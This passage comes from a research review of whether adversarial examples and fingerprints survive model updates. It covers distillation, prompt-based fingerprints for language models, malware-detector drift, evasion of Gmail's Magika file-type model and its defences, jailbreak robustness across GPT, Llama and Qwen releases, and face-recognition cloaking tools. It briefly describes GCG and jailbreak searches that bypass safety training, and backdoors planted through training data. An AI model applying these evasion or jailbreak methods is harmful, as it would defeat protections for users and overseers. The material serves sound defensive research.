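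Ordinary adversarial examples also carry over, so the effect does not depend on specially selected ones. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) tested ImageNet adversarial images made for a teacher on distilled students and an independently trained one. The images fooled the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time, more often than the independent student. The difference disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a convolutional network. Perhaps a student inherits the teacher's mistakes only if it can represent them in a similar way. Lukas and colleagues' students included architectures different from their teacher's, but all were convolutional networks.

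Something similar can happen with text. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a small language model on text with every "the" changed to "tha", and its students picked up the error. The misspelling was not an adversarial input, but it reached the students only through the teacher's outputs.

### Prompts as fingerprints for language models

Fingerprints for language models use an optimized prompt instead of an altered image. For *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 common-sense questions, each with a wrong answer, such as that the sun rises in the north. For each question, they searched for 32 nonsense tokens that made the original model give the wrong answer. They used only word fragments and excluded the answer's keyword, so that the nonsense would carry little meaning for other models.

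They compared these prompts with ones made by GCG, an attack that swaps tokens in a prompt step by step and became known for bypassing safety training. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer.

| Model tested | ProFLingo prompts for Llama-2-7b | GCG prompts for Llama-2-7b | ProFLingo prompts for Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models fine-tuned from the original | 18–58% | 20–68% | 14–32% |
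| Eight unrelated models | 0–4% | 4–16% | 0–4% |
| Others from the same company | 6% and 10% | 6% and 34% | 70% |

The prompts worked at least 92% of the time on Llama-2-7b, so every public descendant had lost much of the weakness. The companies' own chat versions had the lowest rates among the descendants, 18% for Llama and 14% for Mistral, which Jin and colleagues attribute to much heavier fine-tuning. Restricting the nonsense tokens separated descendants from unrelated models much more clearly than GCG did, where the lowest rate for a descendant was only four points above the highest rate for an unrelated model.

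The 70% in the last column is for Mistral-7B-v0.2, which Jin and colleagues describe as not fine-tuned from v0.1. They suggest that similar data, design and training caused the result. If they are right, two releases built in similar ways can share more weaknesses than a model shares with its own fine-tuned descendants. But an undisclosed link between the two models' weights would produce the same number, and the test cannot rule that out.

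Jin and colleagues also followed the decline during training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on 240,000 examples of instructions and answers, with a high learning rate and as many layers as possible. The success rate dropped from 96% to 62% after the first 800 examples. After 40,000 the decline slowed, and the lowest value in the whole run was 24%. Taking the 4% of unrelated models as the floor,

share of the effect remaining at the lowest point = (24 − 4) / (96 − 4) ≈ 22%

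The first 800 training examples removed 34 points, and all the later ones removed at most another 38. This decline differs from the steady exponential decay of the linear model with weight decay. Probably a few fragile prompts fail after very little training, while others depend on parts of the network that this training hardly changed.

In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) optimized 300 prompts for each of five open models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each prompt makes the model slightly prefer one word to another, such as "cat" to "dog", as the first word of its response. They then tested the prompts on public descendants of these models, 463 of them fine-tuned or otherwise post-trained and 230 quantized, meaning their weights are stored at lower precision. Using only the generated text, the method recognized 87% to 96% of the post-trained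 descendants and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones, depending on the base model. It wrongly identified at most 1.5% of unrelated models as descendants.

These figures are shares of models recognized, not of prompts that survived. A descendant can lose many preferences and still resemble its base model more than an unrelated model does. The average distance between a descendant's fingerprint and the original, which should equal the share of prompts that changed, was 0.40. Such losses are expected, because with the default settings the part of the formula that compares the two words is smallest when they are exactly tied. For unrelated models the distance was 0.86, which is puzzling because chance alone would give about 0.5 for a choice between two words.

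Prompt design mattered more for language models than input design did for images. When Hu and colleagues used IPGuard's formula in their own procedure, it identified none of the descendants of Llama-3-8B. Prompts that pushed the model towards a single word identified 99% of the descendants but also flagged 86% of unrelated models. TRAP, an earlier method that *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) classes as an adversarial-example fingerprint, uses prompts that make a model output a prearranged answer. In Hu and colleagues' test, it identified 60% of the post-trained descendants but also flagged 50% of the unrelated models.

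Hu and colleagues attribute their missed detections to post-training that badly damaged the models. This explanation fits the missed descendants of Mistral-7B, which had lost about 20 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It is less convincing for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where the average drop was only about five points on the worst of three benchmarks.

Deliberate fine-tuning removed the fingerprint much more efficiently. Hu and colleagues took descendants of Llama-3-8B that the method had identified and used LoRA to reverse the word preferences. When they trained on the secret prompts, the method no longer identified any of the models. When they knew the procedure but had to make their own prompts with other word pairs, it still identified 17%. When they had only a general idea of the procedure, it identified 97%. A developer could try the same kind of fine-tuning on an old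 model's known weaknesses before releasing its successor, but would need to know fairly precisely how attackers had searched for them.

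## Experiments with fresh, later or relabelled training data

In 2013, the researchers who first described adversarial examples in deep networks also tested them on networks trained on different data. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and a larger one, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 neurons, on the first half. They then trained a second copy of the small network on the other half. Each network fitted its training half without error and misclassified about 2% of ordinary test digits.

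The table shows how often adversarial examples made on one network fooled another. Each cell gives the rates in both directions. The small changes were just large enough to fool the source network and averaged about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The amplified changes averaged 0.1.

| What differed between the two networks | Small changes | Amplified changes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes only | 26% and 6% | 98% and 96% |
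| Training data only | 6% and 8% | 43% and 27% |
| Both | 5% and 8% | 22% and 50% |

Random noise of the same strength caused errors on 2% to 3% of the digits, so small changes had little effect on a network trained on the other half of the data. Amplified changes still caused errors on between a fifth and a half of the digits, but they were large, with an L2 length of 2.8, about the distance between the 4 and the 9 in Goodfellow's lecture.

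The first and last rows separate the effect of the data from that of the starting weights. Networks with different layer sizes cannot share a full set of starting weights, yet an average of 97% of the amplified attacks transferred between them when the training data were the same. When the data differed too, the average fell to 36%, so new starting weights alone cannot explain the fall. These results reverse the ranking in the 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples*, which treats transfer between training sets as easier than transfer between architectures. But changing the number of neurons is a much smaller change than moving from a convolutional network to a transformer, and the comparison covers only three networks.

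### A new sample and a changed source

Two random halves of one dataset differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the samples grow. In a linear model, each set of learned weights is the best possible set plus a sampling error. If the errors in two models are independent, the alignment between their input gradients is roughly

alignment ≈ a² / (a² + v/n)

where a is the length of the best weights, n is the number of training examples and v/n is the squared length of the sampling error. Demontis and colleagues measured alignments of about 0.5 for two of their strongly regularized classifiers, each trained on 5,900 digits. If sampling error accounted for all of the difference, four times as many digits would raise the alignment to 0.8, and ten times as many to 0.91. Old attacks would then work better on the new model, even though it had never seen the old data.

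More data cannot fully align the weights of two model versions if the data source has changed between them. If the best weights for last year's data and this year's data are 60 degrees apart, the alignment cannot exceed cos 60°, or 0.5, however many examples the developer collects.

A data source can change in several ways. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, defines virtual drift as a change in the mix of inputs that doesn't alter the correct label for any given input. For example, new apps might request newly introduced permissions while the old signs of malware still indicate malware. In real drift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, as when a permission once typical of malware becomes common in harmless apps. Hybrid drift combines the two. Relabelling old data is real drift without any change in the inputs.

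Ilyas and colleagues' account of transfer implies that attacks should survive virtual drift as long as the new data still contain the patterns they exploit, and that real drift should weaken the attacks. The closest test with relabelled data is Lukas and colleagues' distillation experiment, in which correcting more of the teacher's labels weakened the fingerprint.

### Adding new classes

Developers often have to add classes to a classifier already in use. In class-incremental learning, they train a model on a few classes and then update it in stages with images of new classes and few or none of the old images. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, measured how well targeted attacks survive these updates.

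The experiments used CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The first model covered ten classes, and each of nine updates added ten more. The attacker had the first model and the names of all the classes, but not the training data or any later version. The attacker looked for a single perturbation that would cause any image to be classified as a chosen class from the original ten. The perturbation budget was 32/255, twice the larger budget in the Inception experiments.

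Success fell quickly as classes were added. One attack, designed to give images the general characteristics of the target class, kept a success rate above 20% for at most three updates, or 30 added classes. Liu and colleagues explain that adding classes shifts the regions that the model assigns to the old classes, which alters the direction and size of the change needed to reach the target. An old example may then be assigned to a different wrong class, or have no more effect than harmless noise.

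The next table gives the average success over all ten versions, including the first. The momentum attack is a variant of the basic iterative method that carries part of each step into the next and uses only the first model's gradients.

| How the developer updates the model | Momentum attack, CIFAR-100 | Liu's attack, CIFAR-100 | Momentum attack, ImageNet subset | Liu's attack, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
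| Fine-tuning on the new classes only | 7% | 9% | 10% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning with some stored old images | 13% | 38% | 9% | 19% |
| DER, which expands the network | 37% | 63% | 26% | 33% |
| PodNet, which distils the old model into the new one | 44% | 85% | 68% | 84% |
| Average of nine update methods | 22% | 50% | 21% | 30% |

Assuming the momentum attack worked every time on the first model, its average success rate on the nine later versions was 13% for CIFAR-100 and 12% for the ImageNet subset.

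The figures in the first row are low because a model fine-tuned only on new classes forgets the old ones, not because it is secure. Its average accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images was 26%. The target was always an old class, so such a model seldom gives that label to any image. Liu and colleagues left out untargeted attacks, reasoning that a large enough change misleads these models anyway.

PodNet had the opposite effect. It distils each version from the previous one, which helps preserve the old classes but evidently also preserves the old weaknesses. Distillation does not always have this result, since iCaRL also uses it and held the momentum attack to 18% on CIFAR-100.

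Liu's attack pushes the altered image towards a general idea of the target class, taken from CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with captions. The image must also fool the first model, so the alteration still works there but depends less on the peculiarities of that model. On CIFAR-100, this closed 36% of the gap between a perfect score and the score of the attack that used only the first model's gradients. On the ImageNet subset, it closed 11%. Scores varied with the target class, averaging 87% for "bicycle" and 18% for "cloud" over five update methods on CIFAR-100.

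Liu and colleagues' attack had an average success rate 31 percentage points higher than that of six rival attacks, but much of that lead existed before the first update. On the later versions alone, their attack averaged 35.5% and the rivals 6.7%. If these figures cover the same tests as the overall averages, Liu's attack must have succeeded about 80% of the time on the first model, and the rivals only 26%. Liu's attack would then have kept 44% of its initial success rate on the later versions, compared with 26% for the rivals. It did last better, but by a smaller margin than the 31-point lead suggests.

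All the later versions inherited at least some weights, but not every attack survived. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on the original data, nearly all of their fingerprint images kept the wrong label. Liu's updates brought in new images and new labels, and most targeted attacks failed. The attacks differed too, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the data, but it agrees with the linear model, in which new data can remove an inherited weakness quickly. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) studied a different kind of attack, the backdoor, which is a hidden trigger planted by tampering with the training data. It found that backdoors gradually stopped working as a model was repeatedly fine-tuned on fresh, drifting data.

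### Android malware from 2008 to 2020

In malware detection, the data change without the developer planning it. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* tracks this change across 13 years of data from KronoDroid, a dated collection of malicious and harmless Android apps. Some detectors used static features, such as the permissions an app requests, and others used dynamic features, which count the calls a running app makes to the operating system. The study compares three arrangements.

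| Arrangement | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Same-year | one year | other apps from that year |
| Cross-year | one year | later years, with no update |
| Expanding window | all years up to a given one | later years |

For each training set, the study trains a logistic regression as a simple stand-in, uses it to make new adversarial examples, and tests them on seven kinds of detector. It does not test old examples on updated models, so the results show how easily an attacker can fool an ageing or retrained detector, but not how long an existing attack keeps working.

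Accuracy on the altered apps fell as the gap between training and test years grew. Under the cross-year arrangement, the rank correlation between gap length and accuracy loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.76. Expanding-window retraining reduced the loss but did not restore accuracy to the same-year level when the test apps came from much later years. The study suggests that the old apps in the growing training set may make it harder for the detector to adapt to recent ones.

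Much of the decline in accuracy on altered apps may have little to do with attacks, because this accuracy also falls when a detector makes more ordinary mistakes. For dynamic features, FGSM changed at most 0.3% of the predictions that had been correct, so accuracy must have been almost the same on altered and unaltered apps, and nearly all of the decline was ordinary ageing. For static features, FGSM changed 18% to 22% of the correct predictions. In several of those tests, especially with early training years, accuracy fell faster on altered apps than on unaltered ones, which is better evidence that age itself made the detectors easier to attack.

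The other attack in the study, SPSA, estimates gradients from random trial changes. It had no success in the cross-year tests, mostly because its changes disappeared when rounded to permitted values. The FGSM examples are only altered lists of features, and nobody checked whether working apps could have those features.

*REPLICANT* (2026) comes closer to testing old attacks. It trains attack policies, which alter malware to evade a detector, and then keeps them fixed while the detector receives three years of new data. However, the files that the policies alter may be new.

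The white-box policy succeeded 0.1% of the time, averaged over the period, against a detector that was hardened by adversarial training and never updated. Its success rate rose to 19.4% when the developer kept updating the hardened detector with selected new files, a practice called active learning. These updates made the detector better at recognizing current malware but undid much of its hardening. When each update also included adversarial examples, the policy succeeded 0.6% of the time, and the detector performed almost the same on ordinary files as it did with active learning alone.

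An update can therefore strengthen an old attack as well as weaken it. Most of the other experiments cannot detect this, because a transfer rate excludes attacks that failed on the old version but would work on the new one.

### Inputs that become vulnerable after an update

Angioni and colleagues attacked each version from scratch and looked for new weaknesses image by image. They extend the idea of a negative flip to attacks. A robustness negative flip occurs when the search finds an adversarial example for an image against the new model but finds none against the old one.

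One experiment used seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all built to resist attack, and treated each pair as a possible update. It tested them on 2,000 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Even when the new model was more robust overall, roughly 2% to 6% of the images became vulnerable.

In one of these updates, an attack's success rate fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%, but its outcome changed for many individual images.

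| Result of the search for an adversarial example | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Found against both models | 34.35% |
| Found against the old model only | 7.20% |
| Found against the new model only | 6.30% |
| Found against neither | 52.15% |

Angioni and colleagues reported the 6.30%, and the other rows are calculated from it and the two totals. The net gain was less than one percentage point, but the outcome changed for 13.5% of the images. Nearly 11% of the previously safe images became vulnerable.

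An old adversarial example can fool the new model only if the new model is vulnerable on that image. The old model was vulnerable on 41.55% of images and both models were vulnerable on 34.35%, so at most 83% of the old attacks could have survived at this budget, if the search missed no weakness. The actual share could be much lower, since Angioni and colleagues made new examples for each model. The classifiers also differ in architecture and training method, so the flips cannot be attributed to new data or new weights alone.

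Angioni and colleagues tried to prevent these flips by fine-tuning the new model with adversarial training and penalizing it for differing from the old model on examples the old model had withstood. Across ten updates with high flip rates, this lowered the average flip rate only from 4.9% to 4.7%.

Fine-tuning to prevent ordinary negative flips, without adversarial examples, did much more harm. In one update it cut the new model's error on ordinary images from about 13% to 5%, but the share of images on which attacks succeeded rose from 41% to 84%. The *REPLICANT* detectors lost their hardening in a similar way, although they were trained on new files and these classifiers only on more CIFAR-10 images. In both cases the developer had stopped training against attacks, so adversarial training may have to be part of every update, whether or not the data have changed.

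### An experiment that varies data and weights separately

No study described so far tests the same adversarial examples on models whose training data and starting weights vary independently. Cao and colleagues varied the weights with the data fixed, Schaeffer and colleagues changed part of the data but kept the same starting weights, and the Android study used a single random seed throughout.

A two-by-two experiment would fill the gap. Researchers would split a dataset into equal random samples, A and B, and train a source model on A from random starting weights. They would make a fixed set of adversarial examples on this model and replay them on four kinds of successor:

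| Starting weights | Trained on sample A | Trained on sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Same random weights as the source model | only the order of the data changes | only the data change |
| New random weights | only the weights change | both change |

The starting weights have to be the original random ones, because a successor that started from the finished source model would already have learned from A. A third row could start from the finished model to measure the added effect of inheriting its trained weights. Each training run should use its own random order of images, or the top-left model would reproduce the source model.

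The linear model gives a prediction for the four cells. Let a be the length of the learned part of the weights, b the length of the inherited part, and c the alignment between what the two samples teach. If both samples leave the same directions untouched, the gradient alignments with the source model are

| Starting weights | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | (c·a² + b²) / (a² + b²) |
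| New | a² / (a² + b²) | c·a² / (a² + b²) |

With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.5, these come to 1 and 0.9 in the top row and 0.2 and 0.1 in the bottom row. Changing the weights lowers the value by 0.8 whichever sample the developer uses, and changing the data lowers it by 0.1 whichever weights the model starts from. With a = 2 and b = 1, the data matter more, lowering the value by 0.4 compared with 0.2 for the weights. In a deep network the two effects might not add up. New data could weaken an attack only slightly when the weights are shared but much more when the weights are also new. Testing for this would require an experiment with all four cells.

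One successor in each cell would not be enough. PGD's transfer rates to the 14 other models that Liao and colleagues trained ranged from 49% to 76%, which suggests a standard deviation of about eight points. With ten successors per cell, the standard error of the difference between two cells would be

8 × √(2/10) ≈ 3.6 points

so the experiment could reliably detect differences of about seven points. It would also need several source models, because the source model's seed affects the result. The adversarial examples should include both weak and strong ones, and the researchers should run the unaltered originals through every successor to remove ordinary mistakes from the count.

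Researchers could study drift by adding a third column with a later sample of the same size. If the later sample were larger, a successor might resist old attacks simply because it had more data. The Android study also controls for size, using a training set drawn from all the earlier years but the same size as a single year's.

Malware researchers already update detectors in both ways. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) calls them cold-start retraining, which uses all the available data, and warm-start fine-tuning, which uses the newly labelled files. During an ordinary update, a team could do both with the same new files, then test its old adversarial examples on each detector to compare continuing from the old weights with starting from new ones.

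## Evidence from deployed systems and successive public releases

Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages, because running every specialized scanner on every file would take too much computation. A model called Magika helps identify each file's type, so that a PDF goes to the PDF scanner and a Windows program goes to a different one. A file that Magika misidentifies can go to a scanner not designed for it. Google released Magika as open-source software and used the same weights in Gmail, so anyone could get white-box access to the deployed model.

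*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by researchers who were then mostly at Google, reports that changing five of the 1,536 bytes Magika reads from each file was enough to fool it 90% of the time. The test used 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. When the altered file also had to stay valid, reaching the same rate on seven common formats took 13 bytes. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF past the scanners to their own account, although Gmail's other checks limit when this attack can work.

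### A private copy of a public model

The simplest defence is to leave the public model as it is and run a retrained copy in Gmail. When the researchers designed attacks against one copy and tried them on another, 35% succeeded with ten bytes changed. They compare this with the white-box rate of 90%, but that attack needed only five changed bytes to reach 90%. With ten, it fooled Magika on nearly every file, so retraining stopped almost two-thirds of the attacks at an equal budget. Ordinary mistakes hardly affect these figures, because the classifier gets 99% of unaltered files right.

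The copies had different seeds and possibly different training data, since the study assumes an attacker who can collect similar files but lacks Google's training set. The researchers gathered 20 million such files for their own models. Models trained on two samples of that size from similar sources should learn nearly the same things, so the new seed probably explains most of the loss of effect. But the experiment doesn't isolate the seed's influence the way the laboratory comparisons between seeds do.

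The ten-byte limit is also artificial. A person may notice a heavily altered photograph, but nobody reads an attachment byte by byte, so an attacker can change 1,000 bytes as long as the malware still runs. The researchers count bytes mainly to compare defences.

An ensemble attack on enough substitute models recovered almost all of the lost success. In the linear model, such an attack mainly exploits what every copy learned from the data, so most of Magika's weakness probably came from the training files and the design, which all the copies share.

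### Why most of the defences helped only in part

The researchers then made the private model differ from the public one in other ways.

| Difference in the private model | Attack made on one other model | Attack made on many models |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | 35% success with 10 bytes | close to the white-box rate |
| New architecture | clearly less successful | more successful, but not reliably |
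| Reads other parts of the file | clearly less successful | above 90% |
| Gradients "unpaired" from the public model's | less successful | much of the success returns |
| Scrambles the file with a secret key | not reported separately | 20% with 50 bytes |

To change the preprocessing, the researchers shifted the parts of the file that the private model reads by up to a few hundred bytes. An attack built using a single model that read the wrong positions often failed. But the number of sensible positions is limited, and an attacker can train models on a random selection of them. The researchers trained up to 4,096 models. An attacker who could narrow down the positions from the system's answers needed fewer.

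Adversarial training taught the private model to correctly classify attacks made on the public model. The private model then withstood attacks that changed no more bytes than those in its training, but larger changes soon succeeded almost every time. Training against larger changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15. An attacker could also train substitute models with adversarial training.

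Unpairing works directly on the gradient alignment. The developer fine-tunes the public model for ten epochs to reduce

ordinary loss + λ · cos θ

where cos θ is the alignment between the public and private models and λ sets how much it counts. This hardly affected the public model's accuracy and made it a worse source of attacks. But the procedure changes only the public model. The private one keeps every weakness it had, and other models trained on similar files are likely to share many of them. When the researchers trained more models with the same penalty and attacked them together, they needed far fewer changed bytes to reach 90% success.

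The last defence uses AES, a standard encryption method that mixes data in several rounds. Before the private model reads a file, the system splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks and puts each through one round of AES with a secret key. The model trains on the scrambled bytes. Full encryption would hide the patterns the model needs to learn, and even a few rounds reduced accuracy considerably. One round reduced it little and took less than a microsecond per file.

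The attacker had 512 substitute models, each with its own key and seed. Attacks that changed 50 bytes and fooled all of them together succeeded on the private model only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary errors, since random changes to many bytes can also confuse the classifier.

The key works where the other differences failed because it changes what the models learn from the same files. Two models that read raw bytes can both learn to rely on the same fragile pattern. With different keys, the pattern one model relies on corresponds to different raw bytes for the other, so the models no longer get the same weakness from shared data. An attacker can usefully sample reading positions, but there are far too many keys for that approach to work.

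Google now uses this defence in Gmail, so the public weights no longer match the deployed ones. But someone who obtained both the weights and the key would have white-box access again. Attackers who could test many files on the deployed system also did better than those relying on transfer. The researchers suspect the method suits file-type detection because file types have such different patterns, and they don't know whether it would work on harder tasks.

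A developer could also change the key with every release. An attacker who had collected old versions would then be in much the same position as the attacker with 512 substitutes, though nobody has tested this on Gmail's releases. Other researchers have designed sequences of versions for this purpose.

### Successive language models

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial language model with a new seed, so they can only send inputs to the versions the company offers and compare the results. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They also tested open models from Meta's Llama series and Alibaba's Qwen series. The models date from 2023 to 2025.

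The researchers distinguish upgrades from updates. An upgrade is a major change, such as replacing one dated release of GPT-3.5 with the next, or Llama 2 with Llama 3. An update is a smaller change within one version, which the company may not announce. To catch updates, they repeated part of the test every week from late January 2024.

The study covers three kinds of attack, and the adversarial inputs come from different places.

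| Task | Adversarial input | Same inputs for every version? |
|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences, for example as positive or negative | Altered instructions and sentences from public collections, made with other language models | yes |
| Refuse harmful requests | Jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules, from three automatic search methods | no, the search uses the tested model's answers |
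| Choose a true answer over a false one | False answers written by Mistral-7B | yes |

None of these inputs started as an attack on an earlier version of the model under test. If the altered sentences fool an old release and a new release 40% of the time each, the new one is no more robust, but it may fail on different sentences. Even if both fail on the same sentences, the cause may be a weakness they share with the small model used to generate those sentences. Without a test that replays attacks made on the old release against the new one, the results show only whether newer models are harder to fool.

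Newer versions were not consistently harder to fool. The next table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy at judging whether film reviews are positive, without worked examples in the prompt. The last column is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy with ordinary instructions.

| Release of GPT-3.5 | Ordinary instructions | Altered instructions | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87% | 56% | 36% |
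| November 2023 | 19% | 4% | 80% |
| January 2024 | 74% | 43% | 42% |

The November release scored 19% on ordinary instructions, far below the 50% that guessing would give, and Liu and colleagues found that it often ignored the required answer format. Much of its apparently extreme fragility may therefore be unrelated to the attack.

A drop in ordinary accuracy also explains most of a decline in GPT-4's scores under attack. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the four releases scored 87%, 84%, 86% and 69% with ordinary instructions and 88%, 83%, 85% and 65% with altered ones. The newest release did much worse than the others, but the attack lowered its score by only a few points. Some of the ageing Android detectors showed the same pattern.

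Other results were just as mixed. Among Qwen models with 32 billion weights, upgraded models lost a larger share of their accuracy than their predecessors in 11 of 15 comparisons. The newest GPT-4o release resisted jailbreaks better than the earlier ones but did worst at rejecting false summaries. The November release of GPT-3.5 classified sentences poorly but resisted jailbreaks best of the three.

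OpenAI added new safety systems at the time of that release, and Liu and colleagues suspect that these harmed the model's other abilities. They tested this by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples. The Qwen model became much better at refusing jailbreaks but worse on three of the sentence tasks. This shows that safety training can have both effects, but not that it did in GPT-3.5, whose training is secret.

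The weekly tests showed one clear change, after OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June release to the January one on 16 February 2024. Accuracy fell on three tasks, with or without an attack, and rose on another. Anyone using the general name would have seen these changes without choosing a new model. GPT-4 hardly changed during the tests.

A company may also have trained a later model on the public test sets. If a newer model did resist the old sentences better, the reason might only be that its training data included the answers. Liu and colleagues think much overlap is unlikely, but they could not inspect OpenAI's or Meta's training data.

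### Altered photographs and later face recognition

An attack meant to hide people from face recognition has to keep working for years. Fawkes, a tool from the University of Chicago, slightly alters a user's photographs before they are posted online. If a company builds a face recognition system with the altered photographs, the system should fail to recognize that user in later, unaltered ones.

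Such a system uses a feature extractor, a network that turns each face into a list of numbers, and matches a new photograph to the stored one with the closest numbers. Fawkes changes a photograph before the company copies it, so that its numbers move away from the person's real ones. The stored photograph is an adversarial example against the feature extractor, although the mistake appears only when the system receives another picture of the person. The photograph's owner cannot change the company's copy, but the company can run a newer extractor on it at any time.

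*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, against seven extractors: five older models, MagFace (March 2021), and a version of CLIP (January 2021) that the researchers fine-tuned on faces. In each test, they altered all the stored photographs of one celebrity and measured how often the system failed on new photographs of that person. They then averaged the results over 20 celebrities.

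| Tool | Worked against | Failed against |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | the extractor it was built on | the six others |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | the five older extractors | MagFace and CLIP |
| LowKey (January 2021) | the five older extractors and MagFace | CLIP |

The results show that a change of extractor can end the protection, but they are weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that a company can defeat these tools just by waiting for better models. Fawkes 0.3 failed against extractors that already existed when it came out. MagFace appeared a month before the version of Fawkes that failed against it, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The tools' developers had not built these models into their attacks, which alone could explain the failures.

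The older extractors also allow a small comparison between the effects of training data and training method. Fawkes 1.0 was built on a network trained on the MS-Celeb-1M face collection with the ArcFace loss function. It still worked on a network trained on different faces with the same loss, but it failed on MagFace, which was trained on the same faces with a different loss. In this case, the training method seems to have mattered more than the data. However, LowKey worked on MagFace, so the result depends on the attack, and one network of each kind is weak evidence.

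Fine-tuning CLIP on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to the altered photographs. The researchers then averaged the fine-tuned weights with those of the original CLIP, giving the fine-tuned weights 60% of the total. The resulting model misidentified 8% of people without protection and 16% of those using LowKey. The researchers report the 60% setting together with its success against LowKey, so the company in this test may have known slightly more about the attack than one that simply waited.

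Protecting a face is harder than keeping a single adversarial example effective, because one usable stored photograph may be enough for a match. When half of a person's photographs carried the older Fawkes alteration and half the newer one, the face recognition system failed on only 6% of new photographs, even though the newer alteration alone defeated the same extractor every time. If a person has 20 altered photographs and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its effect, the chance that all 20 keep it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

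A company that knows about the tools can train a model against them right away. The researchers ran the tools on photographs of 265 people and fine-tuned a feature extractor to recognize each person with or without the alterations. The extractor then recognized other people who had used the tools about as well as people who had not. This training was much easier than ordinary adversarial training, which has to prepare a model for attacks that adapt to it, because the photographs could no longer change.

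Something similar may have happened at Microsoft. Fawkes's developers had said the tool was completely effective against Microsoft's Azure face recognition service. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, they reported evidence in early 2021 that Microsoft had trained Azure against Fawkes, and then revised the tool. But the original Fawkes also failed on six extractors whose makers had not trained against it, so a routine replacement of Azure's model could have had the same effect.

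### ImageNet classifiers from 2015 to 2020

In their ImageNet test, the same researchers took attacks made on four classifiers from around 2015 and tried them on 14 other designs, seven of which are listed below.

| Classifier | Year of design | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% | 89% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8) | 2016 | 79% | 15% | 81% |
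| Dual Path Network-107 | 2017 | 80% | 25% | 69% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 (32x48) | 2018 | 85% | 49% | 42% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 (32x16) | 2019 | 82% | 26% | 68% |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101 (32x16) | 2019 | 82% | 44% | 46% |
| ViT-16, a vision transformer | 2020 | 83% | 57% | 31% |

The attack clearly became weaker, but it still removed almost a third of the transformer's accuracy, so *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* overstates the change by calling the attack nearly ineffective on later models. That description fits better when an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five. By that measure, the transformer's accuracy fell only from 97% to 86%.

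The decline was also uneven. The two classifiers from 2019 appeared in the same month and have the same architecture and the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they differ in their pretraining. Under attack, one kept 44% accuracy and the other only 26%, about the same as a design from 2017. Here the difference in pretraining had as much effect as several years of new designs.

Later designs also tend to be less like the four that the researchers attacked, which included ResNet-50, a smaller relative of the ResNet-101 in the first row, but no transformers. Running the experiment in reverse would help show whether this difference explains the decline in the table. If attacks made on models from 2020 also did badly on those from 2015, much of the decline would be due to differences in design. If they worked well, the newer models would probably be harder to fool in general.

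### Why releases do not reveal the cause

Suppose an old attack succeeds 80% of the time on one release and 30% on the next. The developer may have changed the training data, the architecture and the seed, and may also have trained the model against that attack. Even if the effects of these four changes were fixed and simply added together, an observer would need at least five releases, with suitably different combinations of changes, to work out the starting success rate and the four effects.

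Comparing more releases often doesn't show which change made an adversarial example less effective, because developers tend to make the same changes together. If every version has both new training data and a new random seed, their effects can't be separated, however many versions are compared. The combined effect may also differ from the sum of the separate effects. With a commercial service, an observer may not know when the model changed, or whether a filter around the model stopped the attack.

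The developer can use one extra training run to estimate how much of the drop in attack success comes from the new seed alone. Before release, it can retrain the old version with only the seed changed, then replay the old attacks on both that copy and the new version. If they succeed 80% of the time on the old model, 50% on the copy and 30% on the new version, the new seed accounts for about 30 points of the drop and the other changes for about 20. Both estimates are uncertain because results vary between seeds.

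An outsider who still has the old model can test for a deliberate patch by making two batches of adversarial examples on it in the same way, then publishing one and keeping the other secret. New data, a new architecture or a new seed should weaken both batches equally, while training on the public examples should weaken those more. The test can miss a patch that also works on examples the developer has never seen. The extractor trained on 265 people's altered photographs also resisted the alterations in other people's photographs, so both batches would have failed together.

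## Sequences of versions against an attacker who keeps every old one

An attacker who has stolen seven versions of a classifier can search for a single change to an image that fools all seven, then try it on version 8. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* calls the success rate of such attacks on the new version the compound transfer rate. It uses directional transfer for the success on a new version of attacks made on only one old version.

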